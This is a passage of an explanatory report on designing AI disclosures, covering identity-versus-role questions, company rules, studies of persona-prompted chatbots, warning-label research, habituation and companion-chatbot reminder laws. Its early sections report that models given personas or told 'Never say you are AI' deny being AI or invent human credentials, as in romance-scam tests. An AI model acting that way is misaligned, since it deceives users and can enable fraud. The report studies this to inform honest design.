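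A chatbot can play a role without denying that it is an AI. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes questions about identity from questions about a role. "Are you a human?" is about identity, and the truthful answer for an AI is always no. "Are you a maths tutor?" and "Are you my girlfriend?" are about roles, which an AI can honestly take on. The researchers want models to disclose their identity whenever a user asks about it directly, and to stay in the role otherwise. Users could then enjoy a story for as long as they like and ask whether they are talking to an AI when they want to know.

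Wording alone doesn't show whether a user sincerely wants to know if they are talking to an AI. If a user is writing a detective story with a chatbot and has a suspect ask the detective "Are you even human?", the question is part of the story. The same question is sincere when someone about to send money to a partner they met online asks it. Mistaking the suspect's question for a sincere one interrupts the story for a sentence or two, but if the model mistakes the sincere question for fiction, someone may lose their savings. The model should therefore step out of the role when it is unclear whether the question is sincere.

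Anthropic has a similar rule in its constitution for Claude, which Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, describe as the final authority on how the company wants Claude to behave. The rule, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, is that Claude must never deny being an AI to a user who "sincerely wants to know", even while playing another AI persona. A company can therefore give Claude a new name and personality, but it cannot have Claude claim to be human when a customer sincerely asks. The rule still allows fiction, because the constitution does not count it as lying when Claude plays a role that the user has set up.

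OpenAI publishes its formal framework for model behaviour, the Model Spec (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The February 2025 version made honesty the default but did not treat following an explicit instruction to adopt a persona as dishonest. That provision made no exception for when a user sincerely asks whether they are talking to an AI, so it was more permissive about personas than Anthropic's rule is. The provision does not change the legal obligations of companies that use the model.

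### What models say when they have a persona

A model may not follow its developer's rules. Researchers have tested this by changing the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model) and then asking the model about itself.

Gausen and colleagues asked six text models whether they were AI, using 20 wordings such as "Are you an AI assistant?" under 35 system prompts. Some prompts described a helpful assistant, and others described a person, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane. The researchers repeated each combination ten times, which gave 7,000 answers per model.

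*RealityTest* collected questions from 784 people in 49 countries, who imagined being unsure who or what they were talking to. It then put the direct questions to 17 text models and six speech models in roles such as a bank's customer service agent. Disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92% for the text models and from 10% to 57% for the speech models. Models from the same company could differ greatly. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed 13% of the time, and its later GPT-5.1 did so 86% of the time. The table shows the results of further tests on the three best models of each type.

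In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) assigned personas, such as a neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience, to 16 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He asked the models about their expertise rather than whether they were AI. His first question was "How did you acquire your knowledge?" An answer counted as disclosure if it acknowledged, directly or indirectly, that an AI was speaking.

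| Test | No persona or role | Persona or role | Instruction to hide being an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gausen and colleagues, six text models | Almost 100% for most models | Under 50% for most models | Under 1.5% for all models |
| *RealityTest*, six best models | 75–91% | 52–78% | 3–27% |
| Diep, 16 open-weight models | 99.8–99.9% | 36.2% | Not tested |

The middle column is the most worrying for an honest company. Its prompts contained no instruction to hide anything, yet the persona or role alone made disclosure much less common. A company that names its chatbot Jane and gives it a life story could unintentionally end up with a chatbot that claims to be human.

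The last column is more relevant to fraud. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed its identity almost 90% of the time without a role, but less than 5% of the time when the prompt included "Never say you are AI." This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's rule, although Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that training is imperfect and Claude may not always behave as the constitution intends. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, found that three models instructed to keep up a human persona never admitted to being AI. People who suspect a scam therefore cannot treat "No, I'm a real person" as evidence that they are talking to a human.

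Diep's results should be read differently, because a model that stays in character when asked about its training has not denied being an AI, though its answer can still mislead. One model playing a neurosurgeon described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations, which would give a patient a false reason to trust its advice. Models also disclosed that they were AIs less often when playing the neurosurgeon (24.0% of answers) than when playing a financial adviser (60.1%).

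Diep then tried to raise the neurosurgeon persona's disclosure rate by adding a line to the prompt. "Always prioritize honesty" raised it only from 22.7% to 26.2%, while "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%. Describing the persona openly as role-play lowered it to 12.4%. The line about the model's true nature is worth including in any persona prompt, but its effect varied from a fall of 8 percentage points in one model to a rise of almost 90 in another. Such a line also can't stop a company that wants to deceive users. When Gausen and colleagues put "Always disclose you are AI when asked" before instructions to hide it, models still disclosed less than 25% of the time.

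Answering honestly on request also helps only people who ask. In *RealityTest*, 31% of responses were direct questions about whether the other party was an AI. Others were personal questions such as "Are you married?", requests for a video call or attempts to trick the AI into revealing itself, and 37% did not probe explicitly. On a dating site, a direct question could offend a real match. If 31% ask directly and the model answers truthfully 78% of the time, the top of the range for models with a role, only about 24% of unsure people would learn the truth by asking directly (0.31 × 0.78). This estimate is rough because some indirect questions would also lead to an admission, and some participants described what they would ask instead of asking it. Even so, a company should not rely on users' questions in place of a notice at first contact.

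The exact wording of a question also affects whether a chatbot discloses that it is an AI. Among the text models in *RealityTest*, wording explained 26% of the variation in disclosure, while the choice of model explained 18%. A designer who asks a chatbot "Are you an AI?" ten times and gets ten honest answers still knows little about how it will respond to "hang on, is this a real person?"

Gausen and colleagues suggest training models to disclose their identity even when their instructions conflict with this, and adding filters that detect identity questions and block evasive answers. A filter is like a guard in the safety hierarchy because it does not depend on the model choosing the right words. It can still miss unusual phrasing, and anyone running the model on their own computer can remove it. For an ordinary company, the most dependable arrangement is a fixed notice that the model cannot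 alter and a persona with no human biography.

### What an agent tells other people

On its user's behalf, an agent may phone a restaurant, email a landlord or negotiate with a seller. The person at the other end did not choose to deal with an AI and has never seen the app's label, so the disclosure has to be part of the call or message.

According to the Commission, Article 50 also protects people whom an agent contacts on someone else's behalf. The agent must disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. For example, it could open a call with "I'm an AI calling for Maria Lopez about a table for four tonight." Providers often cannot predict whom an agent will contact. In that case, they should design and instruct it to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to reach a human, including one who represents a company. The rule does not cover exchanges between AI systems if their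 output is not intended to reach a person.

The American laws described above seem to leave a gap when a user's agent contacts other people. The companion laws are about telling users, not the people their agents contact. According to the California Assembly's analysis, AB 1609 covers chatbots that serve or support a business's customers, so it seems not to cover a customer's own agent that phones the business. California's older law could still apply if an agent hides its identity to make a sale.

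Naming the user helps the recipient decide how to respond and tells them who is responsible for the agent's actions, but it does not prove that the user authorised the call. A scammer's agent could also claim to be calling for Maria Lopez. The Commission suggests that agents identify themselves verifiably where feasible, for instance with credentials from the EU's digital identity wallets, which can record an agent's identity and what it may do. This could work for an email or an online booking, but a receptionist on the phone could not easily check the credentials.

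Naming the user can also reveal something private. Someone whose agent asks several clinics what a treatment costs may not want each clinic to have their name. The agent could ask the user before the first call what it may share. The Commission refers to "the person on whose behalf they are acting" and does not discuss anonymous enquiries, so it is less clear whether "I'm an AI calling for a patient" would satisfy it.

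The 2019 sales experiment may be a better guide to these calls than to a chat that a customer starts, because the recipient has not asked for the conversation and can easily end it. If a restaurant hangs up on an agent that says it is an AI, the user may miss out on a table. But the receptionist is entitled to decide whether to talk to a machine, and the agent can tell the user that the restaurant would not deal with it, so that the user can make the call.

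## Wording, placing and formatting the message

The designer of an AI agent has to choose the words of a disclosure and decide where they go. An agent on the phone has a sentence or two before the other person hangs up, while a chat window has room for a footer, a banner, a pop-up and caveats inside each answer. Some of the evidence on warnings contradicts the approach product designers often take, which is to make a warning big and bright and set it apart from everything else.

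### The four parts of a warning

A full warning has four parts: a signal word, the hazard, the consequence and an instruction. According to Wogalter and colleagues, the signal word attracts attention and indicates how serious the hazard is, and the consequence gives people a reason to comply. They recommend explicit wording, such as "Severe lung injury can result" instead of "You could be injured", and instructions that name the type of mask instead of just mentioning protective equipment.

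In experiments described in Pobojewski's *Product warning labels*, the engineer J. Paul Frantz tested explicit instructions. A hidden camera filmed 80 students using a drain cleaner and a wood sealant in what they thought was a study of background music. More than twice as many took a precaution when the label stated it explicitly, for example "open a window" instead of "use in a well-ventilated area".

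"Check important info" is as vague as "use in a well-ventilated area". A legal chatbot could instead use all four parts of a warning: "IMPORTANT: This chatbot sometimes invents court cases. A court may fine you for citing one. Look up each case in a court database before you file." But this is 26 words long, and few people would read it under every answer. Wogalter and colleagues let designers leave out any part that the rest of the message makes obvious. Lawyers hardly need to be told the consequences of citing invented cases, and a caveat beside a citation can be shorter still: "This case may not exist. Look it up before you cite it."

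Vague wording can also put people off. Gong, Peng and colleagues ran two online experiments with 760 participants, using simulated posts from the video platforms Bilibili and TikTok. People avoided posts with ambiguous AI labels more than posts with clear labels or none. A vague caveat from a chatbot might similarly lead users to disregard a good answer without helping them check it.

### What the ANSI format adds

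Many American product labels follow Z535.4, a voluntary standard from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). *Warning Labels and Emotion* (Sheppler, 2009) describes the standard's two main components, a panel for the signal word and a panel for the hazard, its consequences and how to avoid it. ANSI specifies sans-serif capitals for the signal word and a triangle around an exclamation mark as the safety alert symbol.

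*Hazard Identification and Warning Signs* sets out a scale of signal words. "DANGER", on red, means a hazard will cause death or serious injury if people don't avoid it. "WARNING", on orange, means it could. "CAUTION", on yellow, means it could cause minor or moderate injury. "NOTICE", on blue, is for matters other than injury, such as property damage. On this scale, a chatbot's mistake about a refund would rate only a "NOTICE", while a mistake about a drug dose could justify a "WARNING".

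Formatting a warning in the ANSI style doesn't seem to make people comply more. *Safety Signs & Labels* (Young, Frantz and colleagues, 2002) reviewed studies that compared ANSI-style warnings with other styles. In one, 10% of racquetball players wore eye protection after seeing an ANSI-style sign, the same share as after seeing plain text. In another, researchers watched 4,620 people approach a building with scaffolding over some of its doors. A sign made more people use the safe door, but its format made no difference. None of the studies was designed to test the standard. Some of the warnings also differed in content, though the reviewers thought these differences favoured the ANSI versions.

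A third study shows how opinions about a warning can mislead a designer. None of the 37 participants looked at the sign on the wall before they started mixing what they believed were chemicals. Yet when they later rated how likely they would be to wear gloves and goggles in response to a sign, the average was 87.6 out of 100 for the ANSI-style sign and 69.1 for plain text.

The choice of signal word may also matter less than the standard implies. *Individual Differences in Behavioral Compliance to Warnings Representing Varying Degrees of Threat* (Weaver, Gerber and colleagues, 2003) tested 112 students on a similar mixing task. Students wore more protective gear when the instructions included a warning, but starting it with "WARNING" rather than "NOTICE" made no overall difference. Only students who scored high on thrill-seeking responded more to "WARNING", wearing an average of 2.83 of the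 three items, compared with 2.00 for "NOTICE".

An orange panel under a chat box would therefore probably do better in a survey of users than in practice. A common format still has some value because people can recognise it across products. Tech Policy Press' *AI disclosure labels risk becoming digital background noise* warns that when AI labels change their wording, position or strength between platforms, users have to keep relearning what the labels mean, and rarely do.

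### Size, colour and pictures

A message still has to be legible. Wogalter and colleagues cite studies in which red print was more noticeable than black and thick coloured borders drew more looks from passers-by. Older people need larger print. Some studies support using bullet points instead of paragraphs, but a numbered list made no significant difference in Frantz's experiments. Small, pale grey type under a chat box does badly by these standards. Darkening it takes almost no effort, and pooled results for product labels also support making them conspicuous.

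Cigarette packs provide the most evidence on pictures. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 37 experiments, which had 33,613 participants in total. Pictorial warnings did better than text alone on 12 of 17 outcomes. They attracted more attention (by 0.79 standard deviations) and strengthened intentions to quit (0.54). But they did not help people remember the text (−0.03) or make them think harm was more likely (0.02). They also provoked more reactance (0.50), the irritation people feel when they think someone is limiting their freedom. Only one experiment measured behaviour, and nearly all tested people immediately after a single session.

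Many of these pictures are meant to frighten, and fear is appropriate for few AI disclosures. In two of Sheppler's experiments, with 200 and 256 participants, people who felt more fear after reading a product's warning label were more inclined to take precautions but less inclined to use the product. Discouraging use is fine for a moderation label, such as one on cigarettes, but a limits disclosure should usually get people to check important answers, not stop using the chatbot. It also needs to convey how likely a mistake is, and the cigarette pictures did not change people's estimates of risk. If a chatbot explains how to clean a boiler with acid, a hazard symbol may be appropriate, but it should refer to the acid.

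Icons that aren't frightening can help when they show something concrete. A picture of a bin beside "Delete 40 files" is easy to understand, but "this answer may be wrong" is hard to draw. *Warning Signs*, a review of earlier research, reports that people in Pepper (1989) understood abstract symbols less well than concrete ones. In one study of about 4,000 consumers, even the best symbols for hazards such as fire and poison were understood by only 20% under a strict criterion and 50% under a lax one. ANSI requires 85% of the public to understand a symbol. An icon for uncertainty should therefore have words beside it unless testing shows that people understand it alone.

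### Before, after or inside the instructions

In 1987, Wogalter and his co-authors found that more people complied with a warning placed before the instructions for a task than with one placed after them. People who start work as they read may reach a warning at the end too late. But a warning can also work inside the instructions. Weaver and colleagues put one in the middle of the directions, and about 97% of the students who were given it said they had noticed and read it.

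Frantz found that moving safety information from a separate section into the directions raised the share of students who read it from 48% to 82%. When the precautions were also explicit, compliance was six times as high as with the original label. He concluded that people scan a label for whatever helps them finish the task and filter out the rest, so a separate box can make the warning easier to skip. Wogalter and colleagues call the findings on placement within instructions "equivocal", but none of these results supports putting the warning last.

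A fixed footer has both disadvantages, since it is separate from the answer and comes after it. A sentence inside the answer avoids them, especially if checking is one of the steps. For example, a chatbot helping someone repair a dishwasher could write: "3. Look up the part number on the manufacturer's website, because I may have it wrong. 4. Order the part." The sentence also stays with the answer when someone copies the answer into an email. This approach should work best when users are following instructions, as Frantz's students were. Someone who wants only a date may stop reading once they find it, so a caveat about the date should come before it or in the same sentence.

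The footer can still hold information that applies to every answer, such as a link to a list of known weaknesses. A banner above the conversation is better for something users need to know from the start, such as that they are talking to an AI.

### Whether people see AI disclaimers

There is little direct evidence on whether people look at the line under a chat box. Todkar studied AI disclaimers but did not measure whether participants noticed them. The best recent evidence concerns a much more prominent message. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot about a policy. One group saw a card with an AI label before the chat and a banner during it, and 97.8% of them later remembered the label. But 29.5% of those who saw no label also said they remembered one.

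This false recall makes simple memory tests unreliable. Suppose half of a company's users say they remember its footer. If 29.5% of those who missed it also claim to remember it, only about 29% of users noticed it, because (0.5 − 0.295)/(1 − 0.295) ≈ 0.29. The same correction only lowers the result for the card and banner from 97.8% to about 97%. People clearly noticed the label, but it did not make the chatbot less persuasive. Almost everyone knew they were talking to an AI, with or without the label.

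Eye tracking avoids false memories, but recent studies have mostly covered other kinds of AI label. *See, trust, and interact* used it with 60 Chinese high school students who were shown AI-generated news and comments, and *The Cost of Transparency* (Kerim, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) used it with labels on adverts. Another study, summarised in PulseAugur's *AI news disclosures increase reader attention cost, study finds*, compared disclosures of different lengths in news articles. One-line disclosures made readers' eyes rest longer on a spot and move more often, whereas detailed ones did not. This may be because a single line left readers with unanswered questions. Readers said they preferred a detailed disclosure or one they could open when they wanted it. A chatbot could offer the second option by linking a short caveat to an explanation.

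### Louder messages interrupt more

A pop-up is hard to miss, but people may notice it without changing what they do. Young and colleagues describe a close physical equivalent, a label that people had to remove before they could open a filing cabinet. Of 84 participants, 82 noticed the label, but only 14 followed its instruction to load the bottom drawer first. Ten of those 14 had not read any of the label, so at most four people, about 5% of participants, complied because of what they read. However, Wogalter and colleagues cite other studies in which warnings that people had to handle did increase compliance.

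A pop-up also failed to change behaviour in an experiment with AI. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports a study in which AI wrote paragraphs expressing the opinions of 669 writers. Some writers had to acknowledge a specific disclaimer, such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme", before editing the paragraph and again before choosing which version they preferred. The disclaimers had no reliable effect on how many writers edited the AI's text (23.1% without a disclaimer) or preferred it to their own (57.8%). Some writers may have clicked without reading, while others may have understood the warning and still liked the AI's version better.

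Interruptions also take time. Suppose a pop-up takes four seconds to read and close, 2% of answers contain a mistake that users would otherwise miss, and the pop-up helps them catch one in 20 of these mistakes. Then 1,000 pop-ups take up 4,000 seconds, a little over an hour, and catch one mistake (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1). They are worthwhile only if catching a typical mistake is worth more than an hour of the user's time. Catching a poor film recommendation isn't, but catching a payment to the wrong person might be. Pop-ups are therefore best kept for actions where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, and caveats about doubtful facts are better placed in the answer itself. The figures are invented and probably overstate the pop-up's benefit, since people pay less attention to a message they see often.

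Every disclosure in a voice call interrupts the caller, who can't skim past it or reread it. Wogalter and colleagues report that adding a voice warning strongly increased compliance in one study, and they recommend sound for short, simple messages. But a caveat in a call, where everything is speech, stands out less than a voice warning in a quiet workshop. A voice assistant should therefore give the caveat just before the doubtful detail, include one instruction and pause: "I'm not sure about this flight time, so please check it on your ticket."

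### Screen readers, plain words and other languages

Much of the advice on salience assumes that people can see the message. Blind users often rely on a screen reader, software that reads the page aloud or sends it to a braille display. Screen readers generally follow the order of the page's code, so a user who goes straight from the answer to the next question may never reach a footer placed after the text box. The software may not announce a new banner unless the developer has coded the banner to be announced, and a coloured highlight over a doubtful word conveys nothing to a blind user by itself. A sentence inside the answer is the safest choice because the software reads it with the rest of the answer. A pop-up can also work if the software moves to it when it opens and the user can close it from the keyboard.

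People who read poorly need simpler words as well as larger print. Pepper cites a 1976 study which found that many words in the directions for aspirin-type drugs required the reading ability of a 16- to 18-year-old. These included "consult", "persists" and "immediately", which are all common in warnings. "If it still hurts tomorrow, call a doctor" is easier to read and more explicit than "Consult a professional if the problem persists", which contains two of the difficult words. Wogalter and colleagues recommend brief, direct warnings for older adults because short-term memory declines with age.

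Translation matters even for single words. Wogalter and colleagues cite research in which Spanish speakers did not understand English signal words well, and symbols from the Netherlands were harder to understand in other European countries. A chatbot can answer in Spanish while the footer stays in English, so the interface should follow the language of the conversation. The model can write its own caveats in the user's language, but a company may not have staff to check them in every language it serves. For the most important messages, it is safer to have people translate fixed wording and test it with native speakers.

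## Deciding how often to repeat a disclosure

Even a well-worded disclosure in the right place can lose its effect if people see it every day, but if they see it only once, they may forget it before they need it. How often a designer should repeat it depends partly on why people stop responding to it.

### Habituation, fatigue and a decision to ignore

Habituation is involuntary. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains it with a theory that the brain forms a model of what it has seen and compares later sightings with it. The response weakens when a sighting matches the model, and attention returns when it differs. The model also fades during a break, so the response partly recovers.

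Vance and colleagues distinguish habituation, which occurs at the attention stage of the C-HIP model, from habit, which occurs at the behaviour stage. Someone who always clicks "OK" to get back to work may do so out of habit even when they have noticed the message.

Researchers can distinguish fatigue from habituation by showing people something unfamiliar. A habituated person becomes alert again, while a tired person still responds poorly because fatigue worsens responses to everything.

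People can also read a message, understand it and decide to ignore it. Someone who has checked 30 of a chatbot's recipes without finding a mistake may reasonably skip checking the 31st, and earlier false alarms can also lead people to stop checking. Showing the message less often or changing how it looks can reduce habituation, but it won't persuade someone who has concluded that checking isn't worth the effort. That person needs a more accurate message or an easier way to check.

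Many studies cannot show whether people ignored a warning out of habituation or by deliberate decision. In one study that Vance and colleagues list, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and 56% of those said they did so because they saw warnings every day, which is consistent with either cause.

### Five days in a brain scanner

Habituation can start almost immediately. *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (Schneier, 2015) quotes the abstract of an early experiment that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to measure brain activity. Activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further after that.

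Vance and colleagues then followed 15 people, aged 19 to 29, over five days. Each day the participants lay in a scanner and looked at 260 images of software for three seconds each, while the researchers tracked their eyes. The images included 20 security warnings that always looked the same and 20 that changed, each shown four times a day. The changing warnings appeared with a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom.

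On the first day, people's eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per warning. By the fifth day, that number had fallen to 7.35. Within a day, it fell by about 0.25 with each further viewing, or 0.76 between the first viewing and the fourth. It rose by 0.37 overnight, so people regained only about half of what they had lost during the day. By the fifth day, the scans showed no significant overnight recovery. Attention to the changing warnings declined more slowly but did not recover any better overnight.

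Nobody sees 160 warnings a day in ordinary life, and the participants had nothing to gain or lose by ignoring them. The experiment shows how attention fades, but not whether people also stop doing what a warning asks.

### Three weeks in an app store

The same researchers built an app store and told students that it belonged to someone else. Every weekday for three weeks, the students had to install and rank three apps. Before each installation, a message listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data. Of 134 students, 102 took part long enough to be counted, and they saw an average of 4.74 messages a day. About a third of the messages listed a forbidden permission.

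For 55 of the students, the message always looked the same, and the share of risky apps they rejected fell from 87% at the start to 55% at the end. For the other 47, the message switched among 16 designs, half of them animated, and the share fell only from 87% to 76%.

The researchers' statistical model suggests that halving the number of messages would help about as much as changing their appearance every time. Each message a student had already seen lowered the odds of rejecting the next risky app by about 2.7% with the fixed design and 1.2% with the changing one. Each student saw about 71 messages (15 × 4.74). Starting from a rejection rate of 87%, the model predicts final rates of about 50% with the fixed design and 74% with the changing one, close to the real rates. If students had seen the fixed message half as often, it would predict about 72%. These estimates are rough because the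 number of messages seen rose as the days passed, and the model cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

Breaks also seemed to help. The odds of rejecting a risky app were about 2.2 times as high when the message came after a break of at least a day, although this result was only just statistically significant.

Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so some may have decided that the warnings were false alarms. This was equally true of both groups, so it cannot easily explain the gap between them. The students could also reject an app easily by picking another. Checking a chatbot's answer usually takes more effort, so fewer users might comply with a disclosure that asks them to check, even at the start.

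### How habituation spreads to new messages

People can become habituated to a message they have never seen if it resembles one they see often. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, tested this online with 600 people, who sorted pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a box showed their score, and they had to click to continue. Once, a fake browser security message appeared instead. Half the participants saw it after the first picture, before any score box, and the other half saw it after the fifteenth, when they had dismissed 14 score boxes.

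There were four such messages. The table converts the published odds into the approximate share of people who clicked through each one.

| Security message | Resemblance to the score box | Clicked through after 1st picture | Clicked through after 15th picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website asks for the user's location | Closest | 25% | 46% |
| Website asks to install a browser extension | Close | 25% | 39% |
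| Browser asks whether to save a program | Low | 3% | 3% |
| Browser asks whether to open a spreadsheet containing macros | Low | 13% | 8% |

Click-through rose only for the two messages that resembled the score box. To check for fatigue, the researchers showed other participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message. These participants responded to the duck no faster after 14 score boxes than after none, so tiredness or general haste probably didn't cause the rise in click-through.

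The evidence is weaker for the extension request than for the location request. Its increase was significant only in a one-tailed test, which looks for a change only in the predicted direction. The messages also differed in content, not just appearance. A request to save a program is odd in the middle of sorting pictures, and people may have declined it because they were suspicious.

*The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, adds two field experiments and another fMRI study. It concludes that habituation can spread even when people can consciously tell a warning from an ordinary notice, and that a different appearance or way of responding reduces the spread.

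Chat apps also show tips about new features, offers to upgrade and requests to rate an answer. If "Delete 40 files?" appears in the same kind of box, with the button in the same place, users may dismiss it out of habit, even the first time they see it. They are especially likely to do this with an agent's repeated requests for permission. The designer can reserve one consistent style for important disclosures so that people recognise them.

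### Warnings that people heed

Evidence from web browsers is more encouraging. In the spring and early summer of 2013, Chrome and Firefox recorded how users who had agreed to share their data responded to more than 25 million security warnings. People turned back after most warnings about malicious software and phishing, in which a fake site tries to steal personal details. Firefox users continued to the site after 7.2% of malicious software warnings and 9.1% of phishing warnings. For Chrome users, the figures were 23.2% and 18.0%.

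Users were less cautious about certificate warnings, which appear when a browser cannot confirm a site's identity. Firefox users continued past 33.0% of these warnings, and Chrome users continued past 70.2%. One possible reason for the gap is that Firefox, unlike Chrome at the time, let people save an exception for a site so they didn't see the same warning on every visit.

Chrome's certificate warnings also show a pattern that fits habituation. The most common kind made up 56% of the warnings. Users clicked through it 81.8% of the time, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. Warnings about expired certificates made up 17.6%. Users clicked through those less often, 57.4% of the time, and more slowly, with about half of the clicks coming within 2.7 seconds. However, users may also have learned that the most common warning was usually harmless.

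The browser data are compatible with the habituation experiments. A warning about malicious software is rare for most people, fills the screen, names a specific danger and is easy to obey by leaving the page. The line under a chat box has none of these advantages. The browser data therefore support showing a prominent warning on the few occasions when the risk is serious, but provide little support for a permanent notice.

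Research on product labels doesn't settle how often to repeat a message. Purmehdi describes opposing views that repetition may remind people of what they already know, or may make the message less effective (wear-out), as seems to have happened with old text warnings on French cigarette packs. In the meta-analysis, the average effect of exposure frequency was a correlation of 0.12, equivalent to a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation between two groups of equal size. This effect is small and hard to interpret because some studies measured frequency by how much people smoked or drank. Heavy smokers see the label more often, but they are also more addicted. Most studies also tested fairly low levels of exposure, where wear-out is less likely.

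### Laws that set a timer

Some laws require companion chatbots to repeat their disclosures. According to *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), companion platforms in New York must tell users that the AI isn't a person and "is unable to feel human emotion", and must repeat this at least once every three hours. California passed a similar law in October 2025, but it focuses more narrowly on minors. The twelve state laws that Tobey and colleagues compare differ on whether providers must repeat the notice.

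Who benefits depends on how each law defines a chatbot and a minor. Most of the twelve laws cover only chatbots that seem human and keep up a relationship over several conversations. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, apart from exempt uses such as business. Several laws have stricter disclosure rules for minors. Most laws with extra protections for minors apply them only if a provider knows, or should know, that a user is a minor. Colorado and Georgia also require providers to make reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages, although Georgia limits this duty according to the risk of sexually explicit content.

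With a three-hour timer, someone who talks to a companion for 20 minutes a day might rarely see the reminder, while someone who talks for six hours at a stretch would see it about twice a day. After about five weeks, the heavy user, whom such a law is mainly meant to protect, would have seen it 71 times. The students saw the same number of messages in the app store, and by the end those with the fixed design were ignoring almost half of the risky ones. The comparison is loose, because the students had a task to perform and the reminder doesn't require any action. But if a companion shows the same sentence in the same box each time, its most frequent users will probably be the first to stop noticing it.

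### Whether reminders help people who already know

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in a paper published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* on 18 February 2026 that noticing the reminder may not help either. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* identifies it as an opinion paper, so it draws on other research and does not test reminders itself.

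Their first argument is that reminders address the wrong problem. Campos-Castillo told Higley in an interview that several studies found that people with strong attachments to chatbots already knew the chatbots weren't human. Lawmakers expect people to depend less on a chatbot if they remember this, but knowing it did not prevent the attachment, so reminders may not weaken it.

Reminders might even strengthen the attachment. Many people confide in chatbots because they believe a chatbot won't judge them, tease them or turn others against them. A reminder that the chatbot isn't human could reassure them and lead them to reveal more. Research on relationships has found that sharing intimate details strengthens attachment. The user would also be giving more private information to a company that doesn't have a therapist's legal duty of confidentiality. Each step is plausible, but the relationship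 research doesn't show that reminders make people confide more.

The researchers also worry that reminders could cause distress. People can find comfort in an AI companion and still be sad that it isn't a person, and a reminder may bring that sadness back. The risk is greatest for people who feel they have nobody else. The researchers' most serious fear is that a reminder could add to suicidal thoughts in a user who wants to "join" the chatbot in its own reality. They cite a young person who expressed this wish in a final message before dying by suicide. The message is a reason for caution, but it does not show that a reminder contributed to the death.

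Reminders may also help because a notice, like a product label, can bring back to mind something people already know. A person may start out knowing that a companion is an AI and gradually come to treat its affection as real. New York's sentence about emotion addresses this belief, which a plain identity disclosure does not. A notice after three hours also interrupts the conversation, which might prompt someone to stop for the night even if they learn nothing new from it. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo themselves accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts if designers choose the wording and timing carefully.

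Neither side has strong evidence about what reminders do over time. Campos-Castillo says there is no clear evidence that they prevent attachment, and the evidence for harm is indirect. Researchers could settle much of this by randomly assigning users of companion chatbots to receive reminders or not for several weeks, then comparing the two groups' dependence, distress and time spent with the chatbot. They would need to report results separately for isolated users, because an average benefit could hide harm to them, and provide safeguards for anyone who became distressed.

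### Choosing when to repeat

Repeating a disclosure on a timer is simple, and a regulator can easily check that it happens. It doesn't rely on the model to recognise a risky or confused conversation, so it also reaches people whose confusion doesn't show. But the timing doesn't depend on what the user is doing, so a reminder can interrupt them in the middle of a painful story. Where a law such as New York's sets only the longest permitted gap, a designer can reduce this problem by showing the reminder early. If the limit is three hours and the conversation reaches a natural pause after two and a half, the companion can show the reminder then and restart the clock.

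Showing a disclosure when the topic or risk changes works best for disclosures about an agent's limits, because the message appears when it is relevant and stays rare enough to stand out. Suppose someone asks a chatbot 40 questions a week, two of them about doses of medicine. A caveat about doses under every answer would appear 40 times but be relevant only twice. If the chatbot instead shows the caveat only when it detects a dose question, and it recognises 90% of dose questions and mistakes 5% of the others for dose questions, the user sees the caveat about 3.7 times a week (2 × 0.9 + 38 × 0.05), and it is relevant about half of those times.

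With these invented figures, the user sees less than a tenth as many caveats, but one dose question in ten gets none, which may falsely reassure the user. A more cautious setting would miss fewer questions but show more unnecessary caveats. The designer also has to decide what counts as a new risk. Ten follow-up questions about the same tablet probably don't need ten caveats, but a question about giving it to a child needs a new one.

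Two researchers think an identity reminder is more likely to hurt someone seeking support for loneliness than someone in a less emotional conversation, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*. A companion chatbot therefore shouldn't give a reminder just because a conversation is emotionally intense.

**On signs of confusion.** A reminder is most informative when a user seems to have forgotten what the chatbot is, for example by suggesting that they meet for coffee or asking whether it got home safely. Reminding only these users also avoids interrupting the many who are not confused. But the same words may be part of a story, and users may show confusion when they are most upset. If the user sincerely asks whether the chatbot is human, it should answer truthfully and kindly. If the user mentions suicide, the chatbot should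 offer help first. All twelve state laws require providers to have a procedure for detecting such statements and referring the user to crisis services. Unless the user asks or the confusion itself is dangerous, the reminder can wait until the user is calmer.

Designers can vary a disclosure's appearance whichever of these triggers they use, and doing so is most useful when the law or the risk makes frequent repetition unavoidable. The field test supports this, but it lasted only three weeks, and even the changing messages lost some of their effect. The changes have to be visible. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment in which people repeatedly saw the same dialog box, and only 14% immediately noticed when its text changed. Letting the model rephrase a caveat each time may therefore achieve little if the caveat always appears in the same grey line, and it makes the wording harder to review.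 For a reminder required by law, the designer can keep the approved sentence and change the colour, symbol or position around it. Visual changes don't help people who use screen readers, and animation can distract people or make some feel ill, so showing the message less often is the better first step when the designer has that choice.

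## Stating what the system can and cannot do reliably

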